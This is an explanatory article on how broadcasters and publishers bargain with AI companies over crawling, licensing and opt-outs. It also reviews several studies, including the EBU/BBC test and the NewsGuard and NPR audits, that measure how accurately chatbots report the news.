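# How public broadcasters and news publishers negotiate with AI companies over content and accuracy

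## How does news get into AI systems, and who is negotiating over it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity are chatbots that answer questions in prose, including questions about the news. Search engines can also place an AI-written answer, called an AI search summary, above the usual list of links. Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. The companies behind these products do almost no reporting of their own. Their answers about current events, such as yesterday's budget vote, come largely from journalism that newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters paid for and put on the web.

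Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, public broadcasters and news publishers have been in dispute with AI companies over permission, payment and accuracy. Some have blocked the companies' software from their websites or gone to court. Others have signed licensing deals, which let an AI company use a publisher's content on stated terms, or have begun to bargain in groups. Public broadcasters have also campaigned over errors in AI systems' answers. How much they can all demand depends a good deal on how their journalism gets into those systems.

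### One article, two routes

Suppose that a public broadcaster publishes an article on a Tuesday morning reporting that the finance minister has resigned.

The article may become training data, the text from which an AI company derives a model's parameters before anyone uses the model. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically and copies them, takes a copy of the page. The company adds it to an enormous collection of other pages, filters the collection and starts training. The model predicts the next fragment of each text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct fragment becomes more probable next time. Afterwards the model contains no copy of the article that anyone could look up. The article has shifted some numbers, as have many millions of other texts, and those numbers hold no dependable record of which outlet reported what.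 (A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occurred many times in the collection.)

Months can pass between when a company copies news articles to train a model and when it releases the model. If a country replaces its finance minister after the training data ends, the model will name the old one as fluently as it would give a correct answer. If a user asks for a source, the model may name a plausible outlet that never ran the story.

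Training is also hard to undo. Google told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, that it could not feasibly remove publishers' content from models that already contain it. The CMA accepted this in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), its June decision setting rules for Google, and did not require removal. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, likewise describes a block on its training crawler as a signal about a site's "future materials".

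The same article can reach a user by retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question so that the model can base its answer on them. Engineers also call this grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. For example, when someone asks an assistant who runs the finance ministry, the assistant's software turns the question into search queries, runs them against an index of web pages, and passes the text of a few results to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer from that text, and the product usually attaches links. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, and the answer can use information that is an hour old even if the training data is a year old.

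Retrieval gives an up-to-date answer only if the search finds the right page. It may instead return last month's article, in which the minister denied any plan to leave, or a copy of Tuesday's report on another website, which then gets the credit. When the assistant writes its answer, it can drop the words "the opposition alleges" and present an accusation as fact, or attach the broadcaster's link to a sentence that appears nowhere in the broadcaster's article. The misattributed sentence is arguably worse for the broadcaster than an outdated answer, because the reader sees its name beside something it never published. An assistant may also answer from its parameters without searching, or fill gaps in a retrieved text with whatever its training makes probable.

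The boundary between the routes also matters in negotiation. After the main training, companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller body of text for a particular job, such as writing search summaries. The Financial Times and the Guardian's owner were among the publishers who warned the CMA that if an opt-out covered grounding but not fine-tuning, Google could fine-tune on their articles instead of retrieving them. The regulator agreed and counted fine-tuning as training.

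### Crawlers for different jobs

A newspaper might be happy to appear in an assistant's answers, with a link, but refuse to let its articles be used to train the next model. To make that choice, it has to know which crawlers do which job. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of their bots, grouped by purpose.

| Purpose | OpenAI's bot | Anthropic's bot | Consequence of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
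| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Signals that the company should leave the site out of future training |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | The site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, except as a bare navigational link; it may become less visible in Claude's |
| Fetching a page at a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Claude cannot open the page for that user; OpenAI warns that a block may not apply |

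A site's owner states these choices in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers should stay out of all or part of the site. OpenAI's reason for the last row is that a person triggers the visit, not an automatic crawl. Perplexity gives much the same reason for its own user-request bot, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file, as Search Engine Journal reports.

The division is less strict than the table suggests. If a site allows both of OpenAI's automatic crawlers, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the copy for both search and training. A document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes a more general problem under the heading "crawl time vs. inference time". A publisher expresses a preference when a crawler visits, but the use it cares about may come much later, in a product with little connection to the crawler.

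Training accounts for a large and growing share of this traffic, at least in data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In June 2026, training made up 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Crawlers with mixed purposes made up about another 36%. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it stands to benefit from alarm about these numbers. The figures also count requests rather than the articles that end up in a model.

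### Google's double role

Much of the argument about mixed crawlers concerns Google, whose main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for ordinary search listings. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) consultation, which preceded the June decision, found that the same crawl also supplies content for AI Overviews, AI Mode (a conversational form of search) and the Gemini assistant, and for developing the models behind them.

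A publisher that blocks Googlebot drops out of Google Search, and few publishers can do without it. In CMA data from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search and the Discover feed on people's phones brought 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources together. Google disputes the method. The regulator concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" except to let Google crawl them, and the European Publishers Council, which represents commercial publishers, told it the same.

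Before 2026, Google offered publishers some ways to limit its AI's use of their pages, but each had a drawback. Google describes one of them, Google-Extended, as a robots.txt setting with no crawler of its own, which a site can use to keep its pages out of Gemini training without affecting its place in Search. But the setting did not cover AI Overviews. A publisher could stay out of AI Overviews by using a "nosnippet" tag, which also removes the descriptive text from its ordinary search listing. The CMA cites Google's own research, from before Search had AI summaries, in which a comparable loss of detail cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

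Google opposes finer controls. It told the CMA that if publishers could opt out of training separately from grounding outside search, they could free-ride by keeping the traffic that AI answers send them while withholding the text that makes such products possible. It also called a requirement to run separate crawlers an extreme remedy with large costs. The CMA accepted the cost argument, which is plausible for a company that crawls nearly the whole web. The free-riding argument seems weaker, since OpenAI and Anthropic already offer sites roughly the same separate opt-out.

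The June decision obliges Google to let UK publishers withhold content from its AI features without losing their ordinary search listings. The main duties came into force on 3 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, but the first version of the opt-out works only for whole domains, and control over single pages is due in March 2027.

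### What each side wants, and what it can hold back

Search engines used to copy a little of a commercial publisher's content and send back readers, whom the publisher could show advertisements or sell a subscription. Doug Leeds, who co-founded the licensing body Really Simple Licensing, calls this exchange the "implied contract" of the internet in an article by Marina Adami for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. AI answers break this exchange because they use more of the content and give readers less reason to visit the publisher's site. Commercial publishers therefore want payment or their traffic back, and preferably both. Adami describes their usual choice as "sign or sue", though some do both at once, since a lawsuit over past copying doesn't rule out a contract for future use.

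News agencies such as the Associated Press are in a different position, because their normal business is selling copy to other organisations. They can offer an AI company a broad supply of factual reporting under a single contract. David Buttle, a consultant who leads work on a publishers' coalition called SPUR, expects AI products that use licensed agency copy to meet much of the demand for straightforward reports of events. If he is right, the agencies stand to gain from a change that would hurt many of the newspapers that now buy from them.

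Public service media are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the whole public, such as the BBC or Radio France. Many rely mainly on public money, so losing clicks affects their income less directly than it affects a newspaper's. They have more to lose in reputation. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that the BBC reaches 77% of UK adults with news in a month, and people may believe a false claim under its name because they know the broadcaster. Their duty also makes it awkward to withhold content from AI companies, because they have to explain why people who get their news from an assistant should go without it. Even so, public broadcasters often side with commercial rivals. The BBC helped found SPUR with the Financial Times and the Guardian to develop shared technical standards and a licensing framework.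 In Denmark, almost the whole news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one body, according to the Reuters Institute.

AI companies want large amounts of text for training and current, reliable pages for retrieval. They would rather not pay for material they regard as free to use. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more and Amazon and Microsoft try out marketplaces. Small or regional outlets may therefore never get an offer. Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish body, says that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish news but will not pay for it. Her account is one side of a dispute that is now partly in court.

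A publisher can withhold future articles, archives behind a paywall, and its agreement not to sue. It cannot remove its work from a model already trained on it, or stop a competitor from reporting the same news. AI companies can withhold money, links, and data on how their products use an article and whether anyone clicks on it. Without that data, a publisher can hardly put a price on its work. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that some British publishers have put off even testing Google's new opt-out until they see such figures. Google had until 3 December to supply them.

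### How many people get news this way

The best international figures come from the Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute's annual online survey, which covered 97,520 people in 48 markets in 2026. Ten per cent of respondents used a standalone chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

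Weekly use of AI for news varies widely by country. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts it at 14% in South Korea and 4% in the UK, the lowest of any market, and found no growth in the US, the UK, France or Germany. Ofcom's survey found that 21% of UK adults used AI for news. But Ofcom asked about the past month instead of the past week, and Ponsford describes its category as AI apps in general, so the two UK figures conflict less than they seem to.

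On clicks, the Digital News Report offers two sets of figures that are easy to confuse:

| Say they "always or often" click through to the news source | From AI chatbots | From search | From social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among people who use that service for news | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Among all respondents, users or not (27 markets) | 4% | 19% | 17% |

Chatbot users report clicking about as often as search users do, but there are far fewer of them. About 9% of people in those 27 markets use chatbots for news, so the 42% of them who report clicking are roughly 4% of all people there. The 42% is limited reassurance for publishers, because people tend to overstate this sort of behaviour in surveys. The Reuters Institute also classes 38% of these early users as "news lovers", against 22% of all respondents, so the rate may well fall as more casual readers start using chatbots.

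Search probably matters more to publishers' income at present than chatbots do. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. Many in the industry blame AI summaries, but the figure alone doesn't establish the cause, and Google still kept most hard-news queries free of AI Overviews when the Reuters Institute's report came out in June 2026. That separation has since begun to weaken, as Google's Top Stories now appear inside AI Overviews, according to *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026). In earlier Reuters Institute survey research, only a third of people who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked on the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

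Chatbot and search users both click most often because they want more detail, but the Reuters Institute found this reason less common among chatbot users (51% of those who click) than among search users (59%). Chatbot users were more likely to say that they clicked to verify the news or to find out more about its source.

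## How accurately do AI systems report the news?

Fewer than half of the people who get news from chatbots say they usually click through to a source, so most of them depend on the answer being right. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of 113 mainly public broadcasters, and the BBC, one of its members, published one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news. Their journalists found that 45% of the answers had a significant issue, a fault serious enough to mislead or fail the reader. Later tests by other groups have produced error rates from about 4% to about 30%. These lower rates may partly reflect changes in the assistants since 2025, but the tests also measure different things.

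### How the broadcasters ran their test

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) drew on 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The project team picked 30 core questions from what audiences had typed into search, such as "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" It favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to draw on, and it did not try to trick them.

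Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in its own language, using a fresh chat each time. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. Journalists evaluated 3,062 answers in all, and the study's main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to the core questions.

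The broadcasters used the free versions at their default settings. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model, and the EBU lists their models only as "default".

The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had produced each one. On each criterion, they could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments didn't count against it. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant rating had evidence behind it, and a central team checked again.

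| Criterion | What the journalist judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the cited sources support the claims, and does the answer link to any specific page? | 31% |
| Accuracy | Are the facts and direct quotations right? | 20% |
| Context | Would a non-expert get enough information and enough viewpoints to understand the matter? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Is it clear what is opinion, and whose? | 6% |
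| Editorialisation | Does the answer add a judgement that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster? | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

If minor faults count too, 81% of answers had some kind of issue.

### What went wrong in the answers

The assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy. The last two columns below come from the counts in the EBU's appendix.

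| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its poor attribution, although it had the lowest rate of serious factual error. When misquotations are also counted, all four assistants had serious accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" without linking to the outlet it named, or while linking to a different one. For instance, it told CBC's testers what "CBC News reports highlight" about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC News. No other assistant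 made this kind of unsupported attribution in more than 4% of answers.

Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing issues in the study. The overall rate of significant issues is 45% across all four assistants, but about 34% without Gemini.

Out-of-date information was among the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. In response to the BBC, it also wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a 2006 article. Sometimes the assistant had retrieved an up-to-date page and misread it.

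Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity produced two quotations that do not appear in the articles it cited, one attributed to the Unite union and the other to the city council. It also changed the wording of a quotation from Unite's general secretary but kept the quotation marks.

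Some errors would expose a broadcaster to complaints if it made them. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT reported that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed Peter Sullivan's conviction. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had reopened the investigation while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". Of all the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy.

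An answer can also mislead by omission. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which sounds like a small share. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

The assistants did much worse on harder questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Yet the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

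### How precise is the 45%?

If the answers were independent, a 45% share of 3,000 answers would have a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 1.8 points either way. For the 2,709 core answers that produced the 45% figure, the margin would be 1.9 points.

The answers are not independent, though. There were only 30 core questions, and each produced about 90 answers across the assistants and broadcasters. A question about an earthquake whose death toll keeps changing is hard in both Norwegian and Portuguese, so the ninetieth answer to it adds much less information than an answer to a new question would. Each journalist also graded about 11 answers on average, so one grader's strictness affects several results.

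The rates vary between broadcasters by more than chance alone would probably explain. There are 23 sets of gradings, because Yle graded in both Finnish and Swedish, with about 118 core answers in each set. If only chance separated them, nearly all of the sets should have rates between roughly 36% and 54%, but the actual rates range from 26% to 67%. The EBU names several possible reasons, including how well an assistant handles the language, how visible the broadcaster is online and how its journalists interpreted the grading scale.

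Treating the 23 sets as the sample, instead of the individual answers, gives a rough margin of error of a little over 4 points, and allowing for the shared questions would widen it. A fair reading of the headline figure is therefore around 40% to 50% for questions like these.

The comparisons between assistants are more reliable than the overall level of the scores. Each broadcaster's journalists graded all four assistants on the same questions, so a hard question or a strict newsroom affects all four scores in the same direction. The gap between Gemini and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but the one-point difference between Copilot and ChatGPT is not meaningful.

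### Objections to the design

Every grader worked for an organisation that stood to gain from a bad result, since the EBU and the BBC used the study to call for concessions from AI companies and action by regulators. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between products, but not a general bias against AI. The project teams' checks helped, and because they concentrated on ratings of significant issues, they probably removed more faults than they added. But the EBU published no measure of how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating. Bias against AI should matter most for ratings of context and editorialisation, which are partly subjective, and least for factual questions such as whether a link exists or whether the pope is dead.

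The study also has no human baseline. The journalists did not grade ordinary news articles, with the bylines removed, on the same scale, so it is hard to know how much of the 81% of AI answers with "some" issue reflects a very demanding standard. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make errors of this type, and points out that they have procedures for correcting them.

The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources is a more specific problem, because few ordinary users would type it. The EBU reasonably wanted to see how assistants treat its members' journalism, but it suspects that the instruction may have prompted Gemini to credit broadcasters in its text without using their pages. If so, the test caused some of Gemini's 72%, though probably not all of it, because the other three assistants got the same instruction and rarely responded that way.

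Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers but lifted those blocks for the test, so the results describe assistants that were allowed to read the broadcasters' sites. In everyday use, a blocked assistant has to rely on other outlets or its training data. Its answers could well be less accurate, though it would have fewer chances to misquote the broadcaster.

Testing the free versions was a sound way to find out what most people see, but a weaker measure of what the technology could do at the time. The results also became dated quickly. ChatGPT's free default had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, days before publication.

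The most important objection to the 45% headline figure is that it combines sourcing faults with factual errors, so a true statement without a link counts towards it. In one response, Gemini said that Türkiye's status outside the EU was too widely known to need a source. That is a fault under the study's rules, but it would not mislead anyone about Türkiye. The 20% figure for accuracy is a better measure of how often the assistants got the news seriously wrong, while the 31% figure for sourcing is more useful to a broadcaster worried about its reputation.

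### Did the assistants improve between the BBC's two tests?

The BBC had run the first version of this test alone, with answers from December 2024, and published it in February 2025. The EBU advises against comparing that study with its own international totals, because the countries and languages differ. It does compare the BBC's share of the new data with the BBC's earlier results:

| Significant issue with | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
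|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall 14-point fall in problems has a margin of error of about 8 points even if the answers are independent, so some improvement is likely. The 6-point fall in accuracy problems has a margin of about 7 points and could be chance. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement. ChatGPT ran the same model, GPT-4o, in both tests, which may explain its result. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems hardly changed and was 47% in the second test, while Copilot's fell from 27% to 10%.

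The true improvement may be larger than the table shows, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first test and free ones in the second. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant fixing the questions further in advance, so the second test included fewer fast-moving stories. That made it easier, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Along with the results, the EBU and the BBC released a *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, intended mainly for AI developers. It contains a checklist of what makes a good answer to a news question and a classification of the errors the journalists found, so that companies can monitor and fix them. It could also be used to grade answers in later tests.

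Repeating the study would take a lot of time, because some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but no further round appears to have come out by December 2026. More recent evidence comes from other groups, which used other methods.

### Same-day news in February 2026

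*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test, which avoided the cost of human graders. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, software collected new articles from six BBC services: English for the US and Canada, French for Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The model Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's daily articles into 25 multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as which city would host the next round of peace talks. Six models with web search answered the questions, usually within a day of the articles' publication, giving 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

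| Model | Correct answers (multiple choice) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are impressive for events that had happened hours earlier, and well above the 70–80% that the best systems reached on older tests of the same kind. They are also an upper limit, because people who ask an assistant about the news don't supply five possible answers, one of them correct. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without the options. Accuracy without them was 16 to 17 points lower on average and 11 to 13 points lower for the best systems, which would put the leaders somewhere in the low eighties. Gemini 3 Flash's small lead is also somewhat suspect, because the same model wrote the questions.

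The researchers also sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same topic that reported different facts, and the model answered from that page. When a model retrieved the right source, it almost always drew the right answer from it. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when web search was switched off.

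Failed searches also explain most of the gap between languages. The six models averaged 79.3% for the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. One model found an English-language industry site that gave the more widely quoted figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%, which a reader would have had no reason to doubt.

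The models' ranking depends partly on access to BBC content. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, warns that the test penalises companies that respect the BBC's restrictions. Some of the ten-point gap between the two models may therefore exist because GPT-5 avoided pages that contained the answers.

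Suzgun and colleagues then rewrote some of the American and Canadian questions to include a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution or an invented detail. Models that had scored 88–96% on the versions without the falsehood scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing a falsehood did not always lead to a correct answer.

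### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in circulation. In the September 2025 edition, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, had spread false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

The share of chatbot responses to NewsGuard's prompts that contained a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, partly because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. They declined 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. The share of sound answers, which neither contained the false claim nor were refusals, also rose from 51% to 65%.

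The drop in refusals doesn't account for the whole rise. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share with a false claim rose from about 26% to 35%, although the prompts they used to decline may have been harder. NewsGuard attributes the rise to the chatbots gaining web search and answering less cautiously. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that the chatbots drew on unreliable sites and sometimes treated Russian imitations of established newspapers as the originals.

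The problem has continued in 2026. In an audit of claims about Taiwan, NewsGuard found that Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites, for the false claim that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach the Taiwanese president.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the narrative was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR gives no version numbers for these products.

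NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the mistake when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

Answers that met only some of the conditions counted as "muddled", and NPR treated these as failures in the chatbots' overall results. In one case, Meta AI attributed to the magazine *Le Point* a story it had never published, about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

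NPR also compared AI systems with search engines, while the EBU study made no comparison with other ways of finding the same information. NPR examined the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and counted a page as a failure when its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. This is a lenient standard, because one good link among several bad ones is enough to pass. Even so, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search pages did, while AI search summaries did so more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims they covered, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs.

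The test is small. Each chatbot answered 30 questions about 15 stories, so a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and more because questions about the same story are related. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many answers NPR had marked as failures contained useful context and links. The objection that the queries are rare is fair, and it also applies to NewsGuard's audits. These tests show how assistants respond to loaded questions, which may have little to do with how often they mislead people who ask ordinary ones.

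### The same questions every day

The tests so far mostly record one answer to each question from each assistant, so an assistant that is right two times out of three will pass or fail by luck. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried to measure this variation by asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' trade report *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

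Full Fact's staff scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding the spread of misinformation

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But models sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all of it, which could mislead a person in Scotland or Wales about a benefit or a right. Models were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact plans further assessments over the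 next year, and if it keeps the questions and criteria stable, they could become the best public record of how these systems change.

In all such work, the version tested may differ from the one the public uses. Full Fact ran a separate test of false claims on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through the companies' programming interfaces, and warned that it can't tell which versions people are using in the apps.

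### Why the rates differ

Studies of how accurately AI systems report the news can rate the same answer differently. Suppose an assistant correctly answers that the finance minister has resigned and credits a public broadcaster, but gives no link. The EBU's journalists would record a significant sourcing issue. Suzgun and colleagues would mark the answer correct. Full Fact would presumably score it well for factuality and badly for transparency. NewsGuard and NPR would have asked the question only if a false story about the minister was spreading.

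| Test | Answers from | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Any significant issue, sourcing included | 45% |
| The same answers | May–June 2025 | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | A wrong choice among five options | 4–31%, depending on the model |
| NPR | July 2026 | Failing to debunk a false claim fully | About 25% |

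The figures in the last column, 20% in 2025 and 4% for the best model in 2026, don't show that serious inaccuracy fell, because the two tests differ. Without the answer options, the six models would have averaged roughly 72% correct in February 2026, an error rate above the EBU's 20%. That wouldn't show a decline in accuracy either, since a question about an exact figure in that morning's article is harder than most of the EBU's core questions.

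Only the BBC and NewsGuard have repeated their own tests in roughly the same form, and they found opposite trends. The BBC found fewer faults in ordinary answers between late 2024 and mid-2025. Over a similar period, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated more false claims, partly because they had stopped declining to answer. Both findings can be true, because an assistant that searches the web for everything will do better on most news questions and worse on those where propaganda dominates the results.

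The signs for 2026 are good, but there is no direct comparison with earlier results. NPR found a failure rate of about a quarter, lower than NewsGuard's 35%, but it tested fewer chatbots and used different claims. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o mini on identical questions, which suggests that newer models are more accurate, though GPT-4o mini is also a smaller model.

Sourcing was the most common fault in 2025 but has had less attention since. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. This rate is not directly comparable with the EBU's 31%, because the researchers counted claims and the EBU counted whole answers. If each answer made six claims, and each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking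 support, about half the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

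## What are public broadcasters asking AI companies to do?

Public broadcasters were making joint demands of AI companies before the EBU ran its test. In 2024, the EBU called for a coordinated approach to how generative AI uses media content and credits and displays its sources. On 5 May 2025, the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, published five principles, *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, and proposed them as the basis of a joint code of practice. In November 2025, a few weeks after the 45% finding was published, the two organisations and the media association FIPP launched Facts In : Facts Out, a campaign based on the principles.

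The campaign also reworded them between May and November. The May versions below come from the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), and the November versions from FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*.

| Subject | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | AI models and tools may use news content only with the originator's authorisation | The same rule, now headed "No consent – no content" |
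| Value | Third parties that benefit from up-to-date, high-quality news must fairly recognise its value | Third parties that use trusted news must recognise its value |
| Accuracy and sources | Citizens must be able to see and reach the original source | The original source must be visible and verifiable |
| Plurality | Drawing on many news outlets will benefit AI tools | AI systems should reflect the diversity of the world's news |
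| Dialogue | An invitation to formal talks about standards | Technology companies must engage openly on shared standards |

The principles on plurality and dialogue changed the most, from advice and an invitation in May to obligations by November. None of the principles sets a maximum error rate or a deadline, so a company and a broadcaster could argue indefinitely about whether the company complies.

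### What compliance would take

The consent principle would reverse the usual default on the web. At present, a publisher that hasn't named a crawler in robots.txt because it has never heard of it has in effect allowed it in. Under the principle, AI companies would need the publisher's explicit permission. A company would have to keep a record of who had authorised what, filter its training data against that record, and check it again before passing a retrieved page to the model. If a broadcaster refuses permission but another website has reposted its report, the assistant can still read the text there, and the company would have to work out whose it was.

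Outsiders could check very little of this. The Rundfunkkommission (2025), through which Germany's states coordinate broadcasting policy, found that rights holders often cannot detect or prove that an AI company has used their content. Some companies also disguise their crawlers' identity and purpose, which defeats publishers' opt-outs. A site's server logs may show that a crawler took a page, but not what the company did with it.

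SPUR, the publishers' coalition that the BBC helped to found, released its first technical standard in October 2026. The standard gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve, cite or display an article or use it in an answer, and to send those records to the publisher (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). These events all happen when an assistant answers a question, so the records would not show whether an article had been used in training. The AI company also keeps the records itself, so a publisher would need an independent audit to find missing entries.

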